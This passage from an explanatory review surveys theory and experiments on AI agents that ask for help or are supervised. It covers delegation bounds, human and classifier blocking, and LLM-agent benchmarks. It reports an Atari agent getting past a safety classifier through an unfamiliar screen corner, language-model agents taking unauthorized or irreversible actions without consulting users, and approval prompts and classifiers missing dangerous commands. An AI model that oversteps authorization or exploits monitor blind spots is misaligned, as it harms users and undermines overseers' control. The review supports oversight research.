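| 10 billion | 0.3% | 1,581 | 0.00001 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

Over a longer life the agent makes more mistakes, but the threshold shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. The agent can use a small threshold here because covering a line takes relatively few questions.

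### How the questions multiply with the number of dimensions

A robot usually needs more than one number to describe its situation. It might need its position, speed and load, the slope of the floor, and the distance to the nearest person. If $n$ is the number of dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set the number of random checks to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and the threshold to $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. They then prove

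$$\text{regret}=O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big)\Big),\qquad \text{questions}=O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\big)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension and $D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. In the Littlestone case, the terms with $\sigma$ disappear. Both quantities grow more slowly than $T$ for every $n$, but only slightly more slowly when $n$ is large. The table leaves out all constants and the factors in parentheses.

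| Dimensions $n$ | Threshold for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Steps needed before the agent asks only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 0.03 | 178,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on more than half of its first million steps. At a thousand decisions per second, it would need about 300 billion years to get down to asking on one step in ten.

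This happens because the agent has to ask questions throughout its surroundings. To have an answer within about 0.1 of every point, it needs around 10 questions on a line of length 1, 100 on a square, and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube. The formula for the threshold avoids needing this many by letting the agent use more distant examples as the number of dimensions rises, up to 0.28 away when $n$ is 10. Changing the balance between random checks and distance wouldn't help much. By the same theorems, it would lower the exponent to $2n/(2n+1)$, which still means about 518,000 questions in ten dimensions.

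The traps do not seem to cause this growth either. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every error is recoverable. Kosoy's result for delegation avoids the growth because it assumes a finite number of states and so needs no measure of similarity.

The regret bound has the same exponent, but its extra factors include $d\log T+1/\sigma$, which is about 15 at a million steps when $L$, $d$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1. Taking the hidden constant as 1, the bound is about 470,000 points for one dimension and 1.5 million for two. Since the robot can't lose more than a million points, the bound for two dimensions guarantees nothing yet. The number of questions also doesn't stay low if the robot keeps moving into new territory, because the term $D^n$ grows with the distance $D$. Doubling $D$ doubles this term in one dimension but multiplies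 it by 1,024 in ten.

For states on a line, Plaut, Zhu and Russell also describe a simpler algorithm with no hidden constants. The agent divides the line into short intervals and asks for help once in each interval it visits. After using an interval a fixed number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again when it next visits each half. The agent therefore asks most often where it spends the most time. This works for slope limits even when an opponent chooses the states, so a finite Littlestone dimension isn't necessary.

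Suppose the advisor switches actions at a single point on a line of length 1, and $L$ is 1. With 10,000 intervals at the start and a million steps, the agent asks at most 50,000 times, and its total extra risk is at most 0.04. Over 100 million steps, suitable settings can limit questions to about 1% of steps and keep the total extra risk below 0.01. An engineer could use these guarantees, but only for a robot whose situation can be described by one number.

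### What the agent has to know and detect

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent computes distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building even a reliable detector remains a major open problem.

The guarantee is sensitive to this because the total risk has to vanish. In the example with 32 policies, the robot asks about unfamiliar states up to about 2,000 times in a million steps. A detector that missed one unfamiliar state in 1,000 would let about two through, and nothing limits the harm of a wrong action in those states. Over 100 million steps, the smaller threshold leads to up to 20,000 such questions, so the same detector would miss about 20. To keep the robot safe for longer, a designer would need a better detector as well as a smaller threshold.

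The agent must also observe everything that matters. Suppose the advisor can see that a floor is wet but the robot's camera can't. A wet corridor and a dry one may then look identical to the robot, with a distance of zero between them, even though the advisor avoids the wet one and drives down the dry one. Local generalization fails, and the robot has no reason to ask for help.

Finally, the agent has to know a class of policies that includes the advisor's. Suppose the class is too narrow. The robot assumes that the advisor turns back only beyond a certain point on a line, but the advisor also turns back in a narrow strip before that point. The predictor will keep predicting "straight on" in the strip. In most of the strip, the nearest place where the advisor drove straight on is too far away, so the distance check makes the robot ask for help, and it will keep asking there forever, however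 often it visits. Near the edges of the strip, the robot will sometimes act wrongly, and the total risk from these mistakes may not shrink to zero as the horizon grows. The robot therefore loses its formal guarantee, but the distance check still prevents the worst mistakes.

A policy class that is too broad makes the predictor slow and computationally demanding. The concrete version of the algorithm replaces an infinite class with a finite list of at most $(41T)^d$ policies, where $T$ is the number of steps, and keeps a weight for each. For a million steps, that is up to 41 million policies if $d$ is 1, and up to about $1.7\times10^{15}$ if $d$ is 2. Plaut and colleagues point to existing techniques that might avoid listing them all.

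They also suggest giving the agent recorded examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask questions everywhere in its surroundings. This looks like the most promising remedy for the growth with dimension, since many designers already have recordings of people doing the task. The agent would still need to recognize what the recordings don't cover.

### Other ways to be cautious

An agent can also recognize that it needs help without a distance measure. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* relies on the uncertainty in its prior, so nobody has to define similarity for it. This avoids the need for a good description of its surroundings, which a distance measure requires. But the agent needs a computable approximation, which the paper leaves to future work and nobody has yet supplied.

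An advisor may also be unavailable. Plaut and colleagues would like an agent to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, the way someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model can't represent this, because in it the agent learns only from the advisor.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no advisor but can abstain from acting, in a setting where the expected regret of a single action may be infinite. The paper's cautious algorithm has sublinear regret if all inputs come from one fixed distribution. An agent that knows that abstaining is safe already has some of the outside knowledge that the two-world argument requires. Because the distribution is fixed, the agent's actions don't affect which situations it meets next. The result therefore covers actions that cause enormous losses, but not a robot that drives itself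 into a place it can't leave.

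## What has happened when people supervised learning agents in practice?

The agents designed by Kosoy, by Cohen and Hutter, and by Plaut and colleagues decide when to ask an advisor for help. On a self-driving car's test drive, the person behind the wheel watches the road and takes over when she expects trouble, without the car requesting help.

The two arrangements differ in who has to notice the danger. An agent that asks for help has to notice that it might be in danger, but its advisor can do other work until it asks. If a supervisor (an advisor who watches every step and can stop any action) blocks dangerous actions instead, the agent can be completely ignorant of the danger, but the supervisor has to spot every danger in time, for as long as the agent runs.

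### A program between the agent and the world

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave a general scheme for blocking an agent's actions. A program passes messages back and forth between the agent and its world. The program doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so it can be used with any learning algorithm.

One example is a grid with a goal worth 1 point and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move, leaves the agent on the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent learns to avoid the lava without falling in. The program also records the move so that it can block the same move later without the person's help. In a small enough world, the person can stop watching once the agent has tried every fatal action once.

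The two-world argument does not apply here, because the agent can safely test a fatal action when someone who already knows the outcome responds in place of the environment.

People rarely know exactly how good each action is. Suppose a person can estimate every action's long-run value to within $\beta$. The program blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate in that state. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and every other action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too high. But an allowed action may be up to $4\beta$ worse than the best one.

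If values run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the program always blocks the stairwell, but it may allow an action with a 20% chance of leading there. To be sure of keeping the delivery robot out of the crowd, where it had a 1% chance of being destroyed, the person would have to know the values to within 0.0025. Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time, and an agent that took the 20% risk ten times would have an 11% chance of surviving.

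One test of blocking used a simple video game called Catcher, with a speed limit that the agent must not break. Over 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent's total score was about five times worse than the blocked agent's. A program did all the blocking, so the test doesn't show how well a person would do it.

### Four and a half hours of watching

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers supervised agents learning to play three Atari games, which ran slowly enough for a person to check every frame. When an agent was about to do something catastrophic, the supervisor substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

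This lasted four and a half hours per game. An image classifier then learned to imitate the supervisor's decisions. Once the classifier did well on examples held back from its training, it replaced the supervisor, and the agent played on at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain game events to count as catastrophes. Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

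| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

Supervisors could prevent all of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Many real dangers require earlier intervention. For example, Abel and colleagues note that a supervisor has to stop a fast car well before it reaches an obstacle. Even in Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

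Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a huge penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. After it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. It attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games. That rate fell to 3 when the researchers stopped it from learning any further, and to zero when they also stopped it from choosing actions at random.

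A neural network that keeps learning can forget a danger it has learned about, unlike the theoretical agents, which retain everything they have learned about it. The classifier therefore had to supervise the agent permanently. In Pong it did this reliably, even for an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

### How an agent got past the classifier

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote is chasing. Agents learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2.

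An early version of the classifier kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a new way to die by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The classifier presumably didn't recognize the danger because this position looks unlike the rest of the game. The agent's random exploration kept turning up new ways to die, and it kept the ones that earned points, without any plan to deceive the classifier.

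Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the rate in the table.

Suwandi described the same problem for trained models, where good average accuracy doesn't protect against an agent that seeks out the errors. The Atari classifier had no distance check like that of Plaut and colleagues. With one, an agent would ask for help in an unfamiliar corner of the screen, as long as its measure of distance counted the corner as unfamiliar.

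### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to check one observation, $N$ is the number of dangerous examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each dangerous one.

| Agent | $t$ | $\rho$ | $N$ | Supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 seconds | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
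| Pong, agent that already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 seconds | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |

A more careful agent therefore takes far more work to supervise, because the supervisor has to wait longer to see enough dangers. The figure of 111 days also holds only if somebody watches 24 hours a day.

For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they considered teaching a classifier to stop the agent from walking off ledges. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They thought a person would always need more than a tenth of a second per frame, or at least 2,800 hours in all, and they estimated the total at a year or more. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments.

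An agent that asked its supervisor for help could in principle save almost all of this time. If the Pong agent had called the supervisor only for the 120 dangerous moments, checking them would have taken 96 seconds. The same would be true of the careful agent. But the agent would need to know which moments were dangerous, which is what the supervisor was there to teach it.

Saunders and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the supervisor takes breaks while the agent is in familiar states. They point out that the system that decides when to call the supervisor back must never miss a new danger. Plaut and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar states has to meet the same requirement.

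### Do language-model agents ask before they act?

Many recent experiments on asking for help use language-model agents, which carry out a person's request by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most of the agents' training is over before the experiment starts, so the experiments test whether an agent asks when it should, but not whether it can learn a task safely.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which the model has to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. In some pairs of scenarios, the only intended difference is whether the action can be undone. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder, and the agent can either move a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

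The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible. So they took irreversibility into account, but not reliably. In scenarios where at least two of three human annotators would not have acted, the models still chose to act 20% to 59% of the time.

Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user even less often when doing the task itself than when only judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest error rate in the judging test, asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when doing the task. The two tests differed in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

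The exact percentages are doubtful because the scenarios were invented, the annotators were three computer science students, and some pairs differed by more than intended. Still, the drop appeared in all ten models, so a model's description of what it would do is poor evidence of whether it will ask.

The models did much better with clear rules. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three of the models were right at least 97% of the time. This suggests that they can follow instructions about danger but are much worse at judging it for themselves.

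In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 286 whole tasks to complete, based on real cases in which agents had done more than the user authorized. A simulated user was available throughout and refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed.

The agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of the 6,864 runs. They took an unauthorized action in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, so in about three-quarters of the runs with an unauthorized action, the agent hadn't consulted the user.

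The agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where they were likely to behave well anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that asking prevented a third of the violations. Some of the unauthorized actions were also harmless and reversible, such as adding a reaction to a post.

*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Researchers replayed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen, up to the page where the agent confirms its action. One copy of the agent then continued, while the researchers first asked the other copy whether it should submit the action or stop. This question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

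The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but it had almost no effect when the agent had read the warning sign in an email several steps earlier. In theory, an agent bases each decision on everything it has seen, but these agents usually submitted the action even though the email was in their records.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an advisor's answer. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a temporary file that the user had added that morning, without asking first. The agent saves a note that this user wants no confirmation "even for irreversible actions". Later, somebody asks it to remove a step that restores a storage system's access rules. Without the note, the agent did nothing unsafe in ten trials. According to the note, it should go ahead without asking,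 although permission to delete one temporary file is very weak evidence of permission to change access rules. Plaut and colleagues rule out such mistakes by assuming local generalization.

### A separate model that decides when to ask

A designer can also have a separate program check each action before the agent takes it and decide whether to block it. The program can ask a person in doubtful cases.

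In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose between "execute", "ask" and "refuse" for every proposed action. The training examples came mostly from working copies of business software, such as health records and file sharing. Two language models labeled the examples, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

They measured over-asking, which means interrupting a person about an action that was fine, and under-asking, which means carrying out an action that a person should have approved. Ordinary small models under-asked in more than 56% of the cases that called for a question. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, over-asked in only 3.7% of cases but under-asked in more than 57%, so a low rate of interruptions doesn't show that a model asks at the right moments.

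Chen and colleagues report low rates of both errors for their own model, and they let the designer adjust the balance between the two by setting a threshold. Suppose the model gives "execute" a probability of 0.6, "ask" 0.3 and "refuse" 0.1. Since "refuse" isn't the most likely choice, the program compares only the other two, and "execute" gets two-thirds of their total. The agent then acts if the threshold is 0.5 but asks if it is 0.8. A hospital could set a high threshold, and somebody editing private notes could set a low one.

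### What happens when people approve every command

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several occasions when the company's agents overstepped. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

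An approval prompt would have shown the delete command before it ran, so a developer who read it carefully could have stopped it. The prompt would not have helped a developer who clicked "approve" out of habit or didn't know that other people needed those branches. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these prompts, though most of the commands are presumably harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested how carefully people read the prompts. In it, 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a test environment, and partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

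A second check adds little if the person doing it has stopped reading. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the share to just 89.6%.

These figures come from a company testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But the loss of attention over a session matters for any plan that relies on constant watching. For example, a supervisor of the careful Pong agent would wait about 22 hours between dangerous moments.

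Anthropic says the classifier would have blocked the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the action irreversible. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The request about old branches is just as vague. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

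The experiment with the testers is weaker evidence against delegation than against approval prompts. Kosoy's advisor chooses an action, while the testers only had to accept or reject one the agent had already chosen. Many people who would approve a dangerous command without reading it would not have typed it themselves.

### Robots that call for help

Robots allow a more direct test of the theory because a person can take the controls and choose the next action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people each supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. They stepped in when they thought the robot was failing, mostly after its progress had stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

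An advisor this mediocre can still be sane in Kosoy's sense, so the experiment supports her decision not to require an expert. It doesn't show whether people meet her much stricter condition of never taking a fatal action, because a simulated task can be restarted after any failure.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to decide when to call its operator while exploring tunnels. It learned from 134 recorded missions in simulation. One of the methods they compared it with was a simple rule that alerts the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. They report that the trained robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot.

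This robot learns to ask for help when a person is likely to get it moving again. Its reward depends on how much new ground it covers, and it gets no extra reward for asking before a move it can't undo. A robot trained this way could become very good at reporting that it is stuck and still drive off a ledge without asking.

Some robots can undo part of the damage themselves. In *ARMADA* (2025), a robot arm detects its own failures, so nobody has to watch it constantly, and it can rewind to an earlier position to recover. Its success rate improved by an average of 25.9% over three rounds of training, more than four times as much as with a method that needs full-time supervision. The difference was especially large in tasks like hanging a mug on a holder, where a dropped mug may land on its side and be hard to pick up even for a human operator. The researchers attribute much of the improvement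 to rewinding, though it doesn't help with errors that the robot can't reverse.

The theory's main promise is that an agent will ask for help less and less often while remaining safe. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an agent trained in simulated driving and small grid worlds did need less help as it improved. Its success rate was close to the maximum, with fewer interventions than rival methods. But no real people took part, and researchers could restart the simulations, as they could the grid on which Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee.

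None of these experiments used the algorithms of Kosoy or of Plaut and colleagues, or compared an agent with its advisor over one long run without resets, so they don't test the regret bounds. But they cast doubt on two of the theory's assumptions, that the agent can tell when it needs help and that it never forgets a danger it has learned about.

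## What goes wrong when the advisor does not know every danger?

Kosoy also requires that the advisor never take an action that destroys long-run value, in any state, but even a very good surgeon or pilot occasionally makes mistakes. An advisor may also avoid a danger out of habit without knowing that it exists, or face a situation unlike any it has met. It may never have tried the best action, and something may interfere with its advice before the agent receives it. Each of these problems affects the guarantees differently.

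### A rare mistake can become a habit

Suppose an action ruins everything once in 1,000 uses, and an advisor takes it by mistake once in 10,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the advisor's risk of ruin is about 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001, or 0.01%. If the action yields a high reward and the agent concludes from the advisor's behavior that it is safe, the agent will take it on every step, and its risk over 1,000 steps will be 63%. The agent can easily reach this conclusion, because the advisor's mistake does no harm 999 times out of 1,000.

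Kosoy's agent can make this error because each of its hypotheses pairs a world with an advisor who is sane in that world. The advisor sometimes takes the action under a hypothesis where it is safe, but never under one where it is dangerous. No hypothesis covers the true situation, in which the action is dangerous and the advisor takes it anyway. When the agent sees the advisor take the action, its credence that the action is dangerous drops to zero and stays there. The regret bound doesn't apply, because the proof assumes that the true combination of world and advisor is among the agent's hypotheses.

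How likely this is depends on $\epsilon$, the minimum probability with which a sane advisor takes some best action. Suppose the action is the best one if it is safe, the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the agent drops a hypothesis whose probability falls below 5%. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the agent expects the advisor to take a safe best action on more than 5% of steps. If the advisor hasn't taken it after 58 delegations, the agent concludes that it is dangerous and avoids it. The advisor has a 0.6% chance of slipping in that time, so the agent's risk of ruin over the next 1,000 steps is about 0.4%, which is still nearly 40 times the advisor's risk.

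A much smaller $\epsilon$ makes things worse. If the agent allows for an advisor who takes the best action only once in 10,000 steps, it needs about 29,000 delegations to decide that a given action is dangerous. The advisor has a 95% chance of making a mistake before then.

Telling the agent that advisors slip doesn't fix this, because the agent's safety check passes any action the advisor might take, and an advisor who can slip anywhere might take any action. If every hypothesis allowed for such slips, every action would pass the check, and the agent would be doing ordinary Thompson sampling, which falls into traps. The check could instead require that the advisor take the action on at least one step in 1,000, say. The designer would then need to know how often the advisor slips, and Kosoy's proof doesn't cover this version.

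Plaut and colleagues allow the advisor to be unsafe or even bad, but they assume that the advisor always does the same thing in the same state and that some policy in the agent's class predicts every answer correctly. A random slip violates both assumptions. In the earlier example with 32 policies, the robot makes about 31,600 random checks in a million steps, so an advisor who slips once in 10,000 times gives it about three wrong answers. If the predictor ruled out every policy that disagreed with an answer, it would rule out the true one after the first wrong answer. The weighted predictor only divides the true policy's weight by about 2.7 for each wrong answer, and the other policies usually lose more.

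If the advisor makes a mistake in an unfamiliar state, the robot may also record that mistake as an example to copy. But it copies the recorded action only where its predictor independently chooses the same action nearby, so the algorithm seems likely to tolerate a few mistakes, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

In a forum discussion, Kosoy sketched another remedy based on quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best few percent of the things a person might do. If an advisor loses long-run value only slowly, an agent whose behavior stays statistically close to the advisor's should also lose it slowly. For instance, a designer could forbid the agent from taking any action more than ten times as often as the advisor does. The agent would then take the dangerous action at most once in 1,000 steps, and its risk over 1,000 steps would be 0.1% instead of 63%.

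The limit has to apply to whole sequences of actions, because small departures from the advisor's behavior multiply. If an accident requires three unusual actions in a row and the agent takes each of them ten times as often as the advisor, the accident becomes 1,000 times as likely. The limit also restricts good actions, so an excellent action that the advisor takes once in 10,000 steps would stay almost as rare for the agent.

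### Dangers that the advisor avoids without recognizing them

A cleaner might use bleach in the bathroom and ammonia on the windows, always in separate buckets, without knowing that the two give off a toxic gas when mixed. If a robot proposes to mix them, he sees two ordinary cleaning products and lets it go ahead. A robot that does only what the cleaner might do himself never mixes them.

Blocking fails here because it depends on what the cleaner knows. Abel and colleagues' program blocks any action that, by the person's estimates, is more than $2\beta$ worse than the best action, where $\beta$ is the largest error in those estimates. If the cleaner thinks mixing is worth 0.9 when it is worth 0, then $\beta$ is at least 0.9. The program would then block nothing, because an action would have to look more than 1.8 worse than the best and values only run from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on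 the cleaner's decisions, like the one in the Atari experiments, would probably approve the mixture too.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter still prefer blocking risky actions when a supervisor can recognize them as they come up. They compare blocking to keyhole surgery because it barely disturbs an agent that is otherwise doing well.

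The guarantees of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues depend on what the advisor does, so the cleaner's ignorance does not invalidate them as long as he keeps to his habit. Mentee benefits less because it learns nothing about chemicals from his habit, just as it learned nothing about the doorway its advisor kept walking past.

Even an agent that learns from the advisor's habits has to observe what those habits depend on, which the robot failed to do when its camera missed the wet floor. If the robot can't tell what is in the bucket, pouring ammonia into it looks like something the cleaner does every day, and neither guarantee applies.

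The cleaner's habit may also depend on always having two buckets. On a day when one is missing, he might mix the chemicals himself.

### Places where the advisor has never been

Kosoy's definition of a sane advisor covers every state, including those the advisor would never reach without the agent. In those states, even asking for help can be dangerous.

For example, an advisor might reach a certain kind of state only once in a million steps, and take a fatal action there 10% of the time. Acting alone, the advisor has a 0.01% risk of ruin over 1,000 steps, the same as in the rare slip example. But suppose the agent has found a profitable route that passes through such a state every ten steps. Each time, it correctly recognizes the state as unfamiliar and lets the advisor decide. After 100 delegations, the agent has a 0.003% chance of having avoided ruin.

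An agent that only tries to match its advisor largely avoids this problem. At any given time, the agent of Plaut and colleagues is about as likely as the advisor to be in any set of states, so it gets into strange situations about as rarely as the advisor would. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, but to do so it may have to spend a lot of time in states the advisor has hardly ever visited. An agent meant to surpass its advisor therefore needs an advisor with good judgment in a wider range of situations.

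In a forum discussion of Kosoy's work, a commenter asked why we should assume an advisor can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one. Such an advisor would need to understand much of how the AI makes decisions, including its model of the world, because this affects which actions are catastrophic. The commenter asked whether Kosoy had in mind a very transparent AI or a process that builds a capable advisor in stages.

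Kosoy agreed that there was a problem. She replied that it might be reasonable to assume that an advisor acts sanely on its own, but not when it works with the AI. Even if the AI did exactly what the advisor would have done, the advisor wouldn't know the reasoning behind the earlier steps when it took over partway through.

Her solution was to have the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning and to treat the diary as part of the world. An agent that acts as the advisor might would then also keep the diary up to date, and the advisor could read it before taking over. The agent could also start by assuming that writing in the diary has no side effects.

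The commenter thought this solved only part of the problem, because the AI also changes the world. It might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the advisor might not understand reactors. The AI could explain the plan in the diary first, but the commenter saw this as the same as transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but she was interested that nobody would have to add transparency by a separate technique, because an advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it worked, so the AI wouldn't either.

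The diary seems useful for an advisor who has lost track of what the agent is doing, but it is less clear that it helps with a danger the advisor doesn't know about. An explanation can be wrong, and an advisor who can't judge it may read it carefully and still approve a dangerous reactor. The idea was only a sketch in this discussion, and Kosoy hoped that somebody could turn it into a formal analysis.

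### Good actions that the advisor never takes

Some advisors are safe but never take the best action. In the worked example with two actions, suppose the advisor in world 0 never takes $c$, which gives a reward of 1. After 28 delegations, the agent rules out world 0 and from then on takes $a$, which gives 0.5. It earns 500 fewer points per 1,000 steps than the best policy. The agent suffers no irreversible loss, but Kosoy's guarantee fails because it requires the advisor to take a best action with probability above $\epsilon$.

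In the forum discussion, Kosoy suggested relaxing this requirement. The advisor would only have to take a "good enough" action some of the time, and the guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only good-enough actions. If the advisor never takes the action with a reward of 1 but sometimes takes one with a reward of 0.9, the agent would learn to get 0.9 per step.

A designer could also lower $\epsilon$ so that the agent allows for an advisor who takes the best action very rarely. But the agent may then have to delegate far more often. In the worked example, lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the limit on delegations from 365 to about 38,000. A lower $\epsilon$ also makes the agent more likely to learn from the advisor's slips, as the dangerous action showed. The agent may not be able to tell a rare mistake from a rare excellent choice, since in both cases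 the advisor does something unusual and no harm follows.

### When the advice is no longer reliable

Even an advisor that knows every danger can't help if the agent can't trust the advice it receives. Somebody might take over the radio link between them, or the agent might discover that it can manipulate the advisor. The reward signal is also unreliable in such "corrupt" states. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires the advisor never to lead the agent into one.

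Her follow-up post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017), replaces all the corrupt states in the proof with a single dead end, where the reward is 0 forever. The agent therefore avoids corruption for the same reason it avoids a stairwell: the advisor never goes there. But this does not protect an agent that starts with a corrupted link, or whose link fails later through no action of its own.

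The proof also requires that hypotheses agree about the reward wherever they both treat the state as uncorrupted. Suppose a display shows a reward of 1, which is correct under one hypothesis, but under another the display is faulty and the true reward is 0. At least one of the hypotheses has to classify this state as corrupt. A display off by only 1% would have to count as corrupt too, so the model is poorly suited to small or gradual errors, such as an advisor whose values slowly drift under the agent's influence. Kosoy hoped that keeping the agent statistically close to its advisor would also allow for gradual corruption.

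Plaut and colleagues measure their agent's regret against whoever answers its questions, with no separate category for corruption. If an impostor answers from the start and consistently follows some policy in the agent's class, the agent learns to do what the impostor would do, and its regret relative to the impostor is sublinear.

### Failing together

An honest advisor can also lead an agent to ruin. Regret against the advisor measures only how much worse the agent does than the advisor, so a disaster that happens to both adds no regret.

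The table shows this for a choice between Heaven and Hell over 1,000 steps. The first step gives no reward. Each later step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell.

| Where the advisor goes | Where the agent goes | Regret against the advisor | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Heaven | 0 | 0 |
| Heaven | Hell | 999 | 999 |
| Hell | Hell | 0 | 999 |
| Hell | Heaven | −999 | 0 |

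Plaut and colleagues do not require the advisor to be optimal, and they argue that this makes their definition of regret more general than the usual one. The two kinds of regret are nearly the same when the advisor is first-rate, but an agent with a mediocre advisor can meet their standard and still do badly. An agent can also score well on their measure for catastrophes and still be likely to fail. If the advisor has a 50% chance of survival, an agent with a regret of 0.05 has about a 48% chance.

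Over a long enough horizon, comparing an agent with an advisor that does not know every danger can become meaningless. Suppose the advisor earns 1 point per step until it is ruined, and its risk of ruin is one in 10 million on every step. Its expected total reward is at most about 10 million points, however long it runs. An agent that never earns anything therefore has a regret of at most about 10 million. That regret is sublinear, because the average per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

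Over 100,000 steps, the same advisor has only a 1% risk of ruin and can expect to earn about 99.5% of the maximum, so a guarantee of low regret relative to this advisor is useful. Before relying on such a guarantee, a designer should know roughly how long the advisor could act alone without a disaster.

Extra advisors help with some of this. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, whose prior allows for a large negative reward, can have several advisors. Its reward guarantee compares it with the best of them, so adding an advisor never lowers that standard. But their safety result covers only events that no advisor has triggered before, so it stops covering a harmful event once any one advisor has triggered it. The agent also follows randomly chosen advisors for some periods. If it chose among ten advisors with equal probability, and one of them would drive it into a stairwell whenever it had control,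 the agent would have a 12% chance of surviving 20 such periods.

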